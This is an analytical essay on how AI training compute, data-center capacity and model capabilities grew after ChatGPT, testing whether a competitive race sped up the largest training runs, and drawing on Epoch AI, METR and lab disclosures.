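Part of the growth comes from more efficient chips, which a company can buy regardless of how fast it builds. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled only every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The remaining factor of about 1.4 a year comes from the latest chips performing more operations per watt.

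In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the record to pause because it thought no site would be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected the record to return to its trend by early 2028, when Hyperion and a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, were due to open. The record has not paused so far, because Colossus 2 kept growing. Its capacity in late November was close to the trend line, and so is the 1.8 million H100-equivalents projected for February 2027. On that projection, the pause would last from February until late 2027.

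The return to trend looks less certain than it did in June. Hyperion is now delayed until the end of 2028, so Cedar Rapids is the remaining candidate. Epoch AI projected that Cedar Rapids would have 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, when the trend line will be at about 4.6 million.

### The largest training run

Of the three series, training compute has the longest record but the least reliable recent data. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6. It lists Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

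At least one model from 2026 was probably larger. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the New York Times put GPT-6 Astra's training at nearly an octillion (10^27) calculations. That agrees, within the usual margin of error, with the estimate of 7 × 10^26 based on Astra's chips and a 90-day run. Muse Wonder could have reached a similar size, but only if Meta used most of Prometheus to train it.

The next table compares the largest known runs with GPT-4, which took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and finished training in August 2022.

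| Model | Training ended | Training compute in FLOP | Multiple of GPT-4 | Growth per year since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | by December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.5 | probably September 2024 | 2.3 × 10^26 | 11 | 3.2 |
| Grok 3 | January 2025 | 3.7 × 10^26 | 18 | 3.3 |
| Grok 4 | by July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 24 | 3.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | August or early September 2026 | 7 × 10^26 to 10^27 | 33–48 | 2.4–2.6 |

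None of these models kept up with the fivefold yearly growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Starting from GPT-4 matters somewhat, since it may have been unusually large for its time. Starting from Gemini Ultra instead gives growth of 2.7 to 3.0 times a year up to Astra, still far below fivefold.

Epoch AI's figure of five is compatible with this. It is a trend for all frontier models since 2020, many of which predate the slowdown, and the group's training compute can grow faster than the record while smaller developers catch up. Epoch AI also notes that it has little data on closed models after early 2025.

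A company may have secretly trained a model with somewhat more compute than Astra, but not enough to put the record back on its old trend. Fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 would have led to about 7.7 × 10^27 FLOP by April 2026. At 35% of peak, a 90-day run of that size needs 2.8 million H100-equivalents, four times the capacity of the largest site at the time and more than OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Only a large error in the estimate of GPT-4's compute could change this conclusion.

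### Longer runs

A company can also increase training compute by running the same chips for longer. In an analysis of 38 models, Epoch AI found that frontier runs had lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The more recent rates imply a smaller share, about a fifth on a logarithmic scale, if run length grows 1.4-fold a year and compute grows fivefold.

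Without longer runs, training compute would have grown by a factor of 5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 3.6 a year. If longer runs contributed a full third of the growth, that factor falls to 5^(2/3) ≈ 2.9. The computing power applied to frontier runs therefore probably grew at close to the 3.3 times a year that Epoch AI found for both worldwide capacity and the largest site.

Training compute depends on how long a run lasts as well as how many chips it uses, so compute and cluster size don't always grow together. Grok 3's pretraining used 100,000 chips for about four months. If xAI had run the same chips for eight months, it would have doubled the compute without buying anything, and a researcher might have mistaken the increase for the effect of new hardware. If it had used 200,000 chips for two months, the compute would have stayed the same despite the larger cluster. Competition could make the second case more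 common, because a company that wants to release a model before its rivals may use extra chips to finish sooner.

There is also a limit to how long a run should last. Chips and training methods keep improving, so a company that starts later can start with better ones. Suppose this progress multiplies the value of each day of training by e^g per year, that the company cannot upgrade during the run, and that it wants the best model by a fixed date. A run of L years then has to start L years before that date, and its value is proportional to:

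L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much performance per dollar each year. These rates give g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40, so the best length is 1 ÷ 1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expects frontier runs to reach this length around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

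Faster progress in algorithms would lower the limit on run length. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the upper end of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be only 5.7 months. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster. A race effect at the same time could go unnoticed, because it would only replace the growth that longer runs used to provide.

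### What the other chips do

Astra's run used about 255,000 H100-equivalents, just over 1% of the 20 million that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's working capacity at that time, and that the share was probably below half even with the laboratories at Google and Meta included. The rest served recommendation systems, smaller developers and other companies' cloud customers, among other uses.

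The leading developers can therefore grow faster than the industry for a while by taking a larger share. OpenAI's capacity grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while worldwide capacity tripled in 2025. But if two companies together started with 20% of the world's capacity and grew a third faster than the total, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could grow only as fast as chip production.

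The developers also divide their own chips among many tasks. In 2024, only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing budget went to final training runs, as Denain and Wu estimated. The company's later growth did not go mainly into larger runs either:

| End of year | OpenAI's power capacity | H100-equivalents (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 100,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 400,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,700,000 |

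In mid-2024, when OpenAI was training GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, it probably had around 200,000 H100-equivalents, so the run used between a fifth and a half of its capacity. Astra's run used at most 15%, and probably less, because OpenAI kept adding chips in 2026. OpenAI's capacity grew 17-fold in two years, but Astra used only three to four times as much compute as GPT-4.5.

Serving customers probably takes up much of the difference. In a May 2026 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla found that demand for model output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and GPU rental prices have risen by about 30% this year. When chips are this scarce, a company that reserves 100,000 of them for several months gives up a lot of revenue.

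Research takes a large share too. Anthropic estimated that during one week in July 2026, research carried out by AI used about 12% of its research and development compute, and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing such shares regularly, which would let outsiders see whether a company with more chips was using them for larger runs.

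### Anthropic's small training runs

Anthropic is the clearest case of computing capacity growing without training runs growing to match. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It also had access to the record-holding site in New Carlisle. But on 4 December 2026 it disclosed in Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

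New Carlisle could have done that much work in a week. With the 471,000 H100-equivalents it had in December 2025, at 35% of peak, 10^26 FLOP takes:

10^26 ÷ (471,000 × 10^15 × 0.35) ≈ 610,000 seconds, or 7 days

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the compute behind Claude and that many recent gains came from better algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Some of the models below 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier, and some were far below it. The compute total includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), so Anthropic did not get below 10^26 FLOP by leaving out post-training.

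The word "most" allows for larger runs. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, may well have used more compute. One of his calculations assumes 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0. That would still be less than the estimate for Grok 3, which finished pretraining in January 2025.

The disclosure also gives reason to doubt estimates for other closed models. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so inferring compute from benchmark scores, as Epoch AI did for GPT-4.5, would overestimate the compute used in Anthropic's runs. If databases contain many such overestimates, training compute has grown even more slowly than the published trend. A law that applies only above 10^26 FLOP also misses some of the most capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

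### The predictions against the record

The dates in the table come from the delays for companies that reacted to ChatGPT at once. The old pace is the fivefold yearly growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

| Expected effect | When it was due | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher chip sales | from mid-2023 | sixfold growth in 2023 | met |
| Jump in training compute from moved or rented chips | May to November 2023 | Gemini Ultra reached 2.4 times GPT-4; the old pace would have given 8 to 9 times | not visible |
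| Jump from newly bought chips | November 2023 to August 2024 | GPT-4.5, a month later, reached 11 times; the old pace would have given 28 | not visible |
| Faster growth of the largest sites | from about August 2024 | 3.3-fold a year, perhaps up from 2.5 | uncertain |
| Bend in training compute from new data centers | May 2024 to November 2025, or April 2026 with typical slippage | Grok 4 reached 24 times; the old pace would have given more than 100 | not met |
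| Effect of new power plants and chip factories | from May 2027 | – | not yet due |

On the most important test of whether a race effect on investment exists, the chip data were consistent with one. The largest training runs also did not speed up before late 2023, which would have been too early for the effect to be the cause.

Chips in use increased sharply, but the largest training runs that ended by April 2026 fell below the old trend instead of rising above it. By the rule set out earlier, any effect of the race on training compute must then have been small, at least compared with a continuation of the old pace. But that pace may have been impossible to sustain. Fivefold growth was easier when companies could still move idle or lightly used chips into a larger run, as Google did for Gemini Ultra. Without a race, growth might have slowed even more.

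A company that waited 18 months before deciding to build also has until May 2027 to finish its first run. GPT-6 Astra, the clearest case of such a late start, arrived on schedule but was still too small to restore the old pace of growth. Two larger runs could change this slightly. OpenAI began one for future versions of Astra on 28 August 2026, and Anthropic has postponed its next pretraining run to January 2027. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's run will use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. That would be about 70 times as much as GPT-4's run used, or growth of 2.5-fold a year if Anthropic's run ends in April.

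## What the capability data show once the delays are counted

The largest training runs have grown more slowly since GPT-4, but the models have improved faster. Two widely used measures of capability began rising faster in 2024, when most of the data centers that companies started after ChatGPT's launch were still under construction. New training methods explain this acceleration better than larger runs do. It is less clear whether spending driven by the AI race funded those methods.

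### The bends of 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. The scale is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, scores 130 points and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI compared 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and picked out the 17 that set a new record. It then fitted two connected straight lines to those records, testing 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet. The date with the smallest errors was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, which is 1.85 times as fast.

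Epoch AI repeated the fit on randomly resampled data to see how much the result depends on particular models. The 90% interval for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines did better than a single line in 80–90% of the resamples, depending on the statistical criterion. So the bend is probably real, but it could have come a year earlier.

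METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon was about 5 minutes for GPT-4 and almost 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, with an uncertainty interval of 2 to 20 hours for the second figure. Epoch AI found that time horizons grew 40% faster from October 2024 than before. A doubling time of seven months, for example, would have shortened to five.

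The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. METR treats the average time people needed for a task as exact, even though on some tasks everyone who tried failed. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. By contrast, a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

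### Eight curves and four measures

Two lines will always fit past data at least as well as one, so a better test is whether they predict new data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes such a test, published in April. It used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon
- an index of several mathematics benchmarks
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and cannot use external tools

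Epoch AI built the last two indexes itself, because an average score would depend on which benchmarks each model had taken. For mathematics, it assumed that the chance of model *i* answering question *j* correctly is:

σ(a_j × (θ_i − b_j)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Fitting all the answers together puts every model on the same scale, including models with no test in common.

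The researchers then compared eight curves, where y is capability and t is time:

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant progress |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | reasoning models differ in both level and speed |
| Line with at most one bend | chosen automatically | constant progress, or one change of speed |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | very gradual acceleration |
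| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | acceleration at a flexible rate |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | progress that keeps multiplying |
| Hyperbolic | a + b ÷ (t₀ − t) | infinite capability at a finite date |

For each measure, they fitted the curves to only the early data, starting with models up to June 2024 for the ECI. They measured how far each curve missed the later results, then added one more model to the early data and repeated. They had decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months. Because more frequent releases can look like faster progress, they also prepared the data in four ways, such as by keeping only records or only the main releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They also checked whether dropping any single model changed which curve ranked first.

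Three of the four measures had accelerated since 2023. The reasoning split predicted these three best. It draws separate lines for reasoning models and other models, with reasoning models starting at a higher level and then improving two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the test cannot establish an exact growth rate or show whether progress will keep accelerating. The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight, because the importance of reasoning models was well known by 2026, but a forecaster in early 2024 would not have thought to draw separate lines.

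Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, and a single line predicted the results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused reinforcement learning on conditions as restricted as WeirdML's. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reward the model automatically. This contrast suggests that the new training improved some skills much more than others. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to show a change in the rate of progress.

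### A bend in April or a jump in September

OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. That is five months after the best estimate for the date of the ECI bend and outside its 90% interval, which seems to be evidence against the idea that reasoning models caused the bend.

The method accounts for most of this gap. Epoch AI required its two lines to meet, so they could not represent a sudden jump. In Epoch AI's later scores, the record for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year and the record for other models by 6. Straight lines fitted to the two sets of records are about 4.7 points apart on the day o1-preview came out. Since they diverge by about 8 points a year, they cross about 0.6 years earlier, in February 2024. If progress jumped in September and was faster afterward, two connected lines fitted to the data would therefore bend in early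 2024.

Reasoning models still don't fully explain the faster progress, because non-reasoning models also improved faster in 2024. The highest score among non-reasoning models rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months between GPT-4 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in the 11 months up to GPT-4.5. Larger training runs explain only part of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored almost 4 points higher than GPT-4, and Epoch AI estimates that it took about 30% more compute to train (2.7 × 10^25 FLOP).

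The clearest evidence for the new methods comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which turned its V3 model into the reasoning model R1. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training raised total compute by 18%, from 3.4 to 4.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The ECI score rose from 133 to 140, a larger gain than the highest score among other models made in a typical year. R1 also scored over 13 points higher than GPT-4, with about a fifth as much training compute.

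### The bends beside the predicted dates

The table compares the 2024 bends, and two later ones, with the responses to ChatGPT whose first models were due at about the same time.

| Measure | Date of bend | Response due around then |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | April 2024 | newly bought chips |
| METR's time horizon | October 2024 | newly bought chips, possibly the first new data centers |
| Anthropic's own version of the ECI | October 2025 | new data centers |
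| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | new data centers |

These are release dates, so the training behind each bend ended earlier. The first data centers of the AI boom opened in August 2024, a month before o1-preview came out, so OpenAI must have trained that model on older capacity. The timing fits an effect from newly bought chips, but any such effect did not come from record-breaking runs, since the largest runs of 2024 were smaller than the old trend predicted.

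A simple model shows how little faster growth in compute would have achieved by itself. Suppose that capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, as Epoch AI assumes, and compute grows fourfold, effective compute grows 12-fold. A race that raised compute growth from fourfold to sixfold would speed up progress by a factor of:

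ln(6 × 3) ÷ ln(4 × 3) ≈ 1.16

The ECI would then have risen by 9.7 points a year instead of 8.3. Reaching 15.5 points a year through compute alone would have required training runs to grow about 33-fold a year. Under the model, the actual slowdown in compute growth should have slowed progress by only about a fifth, if growth fell from fivefold to threefold. Better methods evidently more than made up for that loss.

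The model's weak point is that it treats algorithms as independent of chips. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a company with more chips can run more experiments.

### How the race could have paid for the methods

Competition can affect research without any new construction. A company can hire researchers within months, give a promising project more chips for experiments, and move people to it from other projects. OpenAI had plenty of chips to redirect, because final training runs used only a small part of its research computing. After GPT-4, it put much of its effort into reasoning models. o1-preview came out 21 months after ChatGPT, which was enough time for a project that began or expanded in early 2023 to succeed.

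The method also spread much faster than anyone can build a data center. DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1-preview. Google had released an experimental reasoning model by January 2025, and Anthropic followed with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. The release of o1 very likely affected rivals' priorities, even if they were already working on the idea. The race could therefore have caused much of the acceleration without making the largest training runs any larger.

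Still, fast imitation does not show that the race caused the original discovery. OpenAI might have developed reasoning models at about the same time even without serious competitors, using money that ChatGPT's popularity would have attracted anyway.

Internal records could help distinguish between these explanations. If OpenAI had already planned to train reasoning models at scale before 30 November 2022, the race can at most have sped the project up. If the project's staff and chips grew sharply after a rival's release, and managers cited that release as the reason in their messages, competition played a larger part. The imitators' records would also help, since a company that took chips from another project in the weeks after o1 was probably reacting to it. Benchmark scores can't show why a company funded a method, because the method improves a model equally whatever the reason.

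### What pretraining loss measures

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published data that separate pretraining from everything that follows. When a pretrained model reads a text, it gives a probability to every possible next token, or word fragment. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1 ÷ N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

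A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that gave every correct token 60% would have a better, lower loss of 0.51. Perplexity is the same measure on another scale, e^loss.

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers measure it before reinforcement learning, so it leaves out whatever that stage adds. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

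| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI's capability score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while its pretraining hardly improved. Anthropic's figures follow the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. This is strong evidence that the acceleration of 2024 came mainly from later stages of training. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 in December 2025 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 in March 2023.

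### Did loss bend when the new sites opened?

OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times as fast since February 2026 as it did before, according to Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They fitted two lines to results that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published for 13 models, all measured on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then. Other ways of fitting the trend give factors from four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

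The date fits the opening of Abilene, whose second building was running by late December 2025, and the individual models fit even better. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.5, which OpenAI apparently pretrained on older chips elsewhere, scored about the same as GPT-4.5. Most of the improvement came later, as the loss fell to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Latent Space calls the original Astra, released in September, the first Stargate model.

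However, larger runs probably account for only part of the improvement. GPT-4.5 took roughly six times as much compute as GPT-4o, by the middle estimates, and its loss was 0.028 lower. At the same rate, a run ten times the size of GPT-4.5 would lower the loss by another 0.036, less than a third of the fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. This could understate the effect of size, because GPT-4.5's run suffered from bugs and repetitive data.

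gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a plausible explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers went on finding improvements and its stock of chips kept growing. Once it solved its pretraining problems, it could apply all of this within a few months. Greg Brockman has described GPT-5.5, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together. On this account, the new chips contributed to the bend, but OpenAI's earlier difficulties largely determined its date. It would also be a one-off release of stored-up progress, so the steep fall should not last.

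According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve reflects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that the test text is small. Anthropic's curve provides a partial check, but the two companies tested their models on different text, so only changes within each series are meaningful.

| Anthropic's models | Fall in loss | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 (March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 0.034 | 0.018 |
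| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 0.029 | 0.025 |
| Mythos Preview to the best unreleased model (November 2026) | 0.025 | 0.043 |

The unreleased model suggests an acceleration after April 2026, but comparing it with released models makes progress look faster than it was, because the earlier models also existed inside the company before their release. METR also considers the acceleration at Anthropic less clear than at OpenAI. New sites are unlikely to explain the acceleration, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took little compute to train.

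Neither the ECI nor METR's own composite index, the MCI, changed slope when OpenAI's loss did. The ECI record rose 14.8 points a year between o1-mini in September 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, and 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Techkoll, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. OpenAI first improved that skill while loss stayed flat. If it later gained more from pretraining and less from longer reasoning, overall capability could have kept growing at the same pace.

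Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that recent progress is also becoming harder to measure. A new bend in the trend could therefore take some time to show up.

### Anthropic's acceleration since late 2025

METR has found signs of a second acceleration at Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3.

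The estimate rests mainly on the AECI, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable choices in the analysis give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the result to 1.4. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI that helps with the research, though it thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

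*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) finds that the scores also fit a jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) argues that only OpenAI's models sped up in 2024, and that Anthropic's began improving about twice as fast only in late 2025. Each company would then have accelerated once, with Anthropic following OpenAI, perhaps because it expanded its reinforcement learning a year later. The steady growth of the overall ECI record up to June 2026 supports this reading. But METR's data continue until October and include unreleased models, so they could contain an acceleration that the public record does not yet show.

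### Why a late race effect is hard to isolate

AI began to speed up research at about the time the new data centers were due to affect training runs. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration. This is evidence against a late race effect through larger runs, at least at Anthropic, but a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. If progress has doubled in speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, all other causes together made it about 20% faster. A race that raised compute growth from fourfold to sixfold would contribute 16% in the simple model above, and METR's interval is several times wider than that.

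The two causes are also connected. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which more capable models do more research and so produce still more capable models, even with constant compute. If competition brought reasoning models forward by six months, the AI research assistants built on them would also arrive earlier, and some of what METR attributes to AI would be a delayed effect of that competition. New data centers also contribute to this loop, because AI systems that do research need chips. A company could use a new site for thousands of AI-run experiments and then train a better model without enlarging its final training run.

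It would therefore be a mistake to subtract METR's 80% and attribute the rest to the race. Comparing companies would work better. If two developers had equally good AI assistants but only one received a large new site, a lasting difference in their progress would be evidence that the site had an effect, but not yet evidence that the race did.
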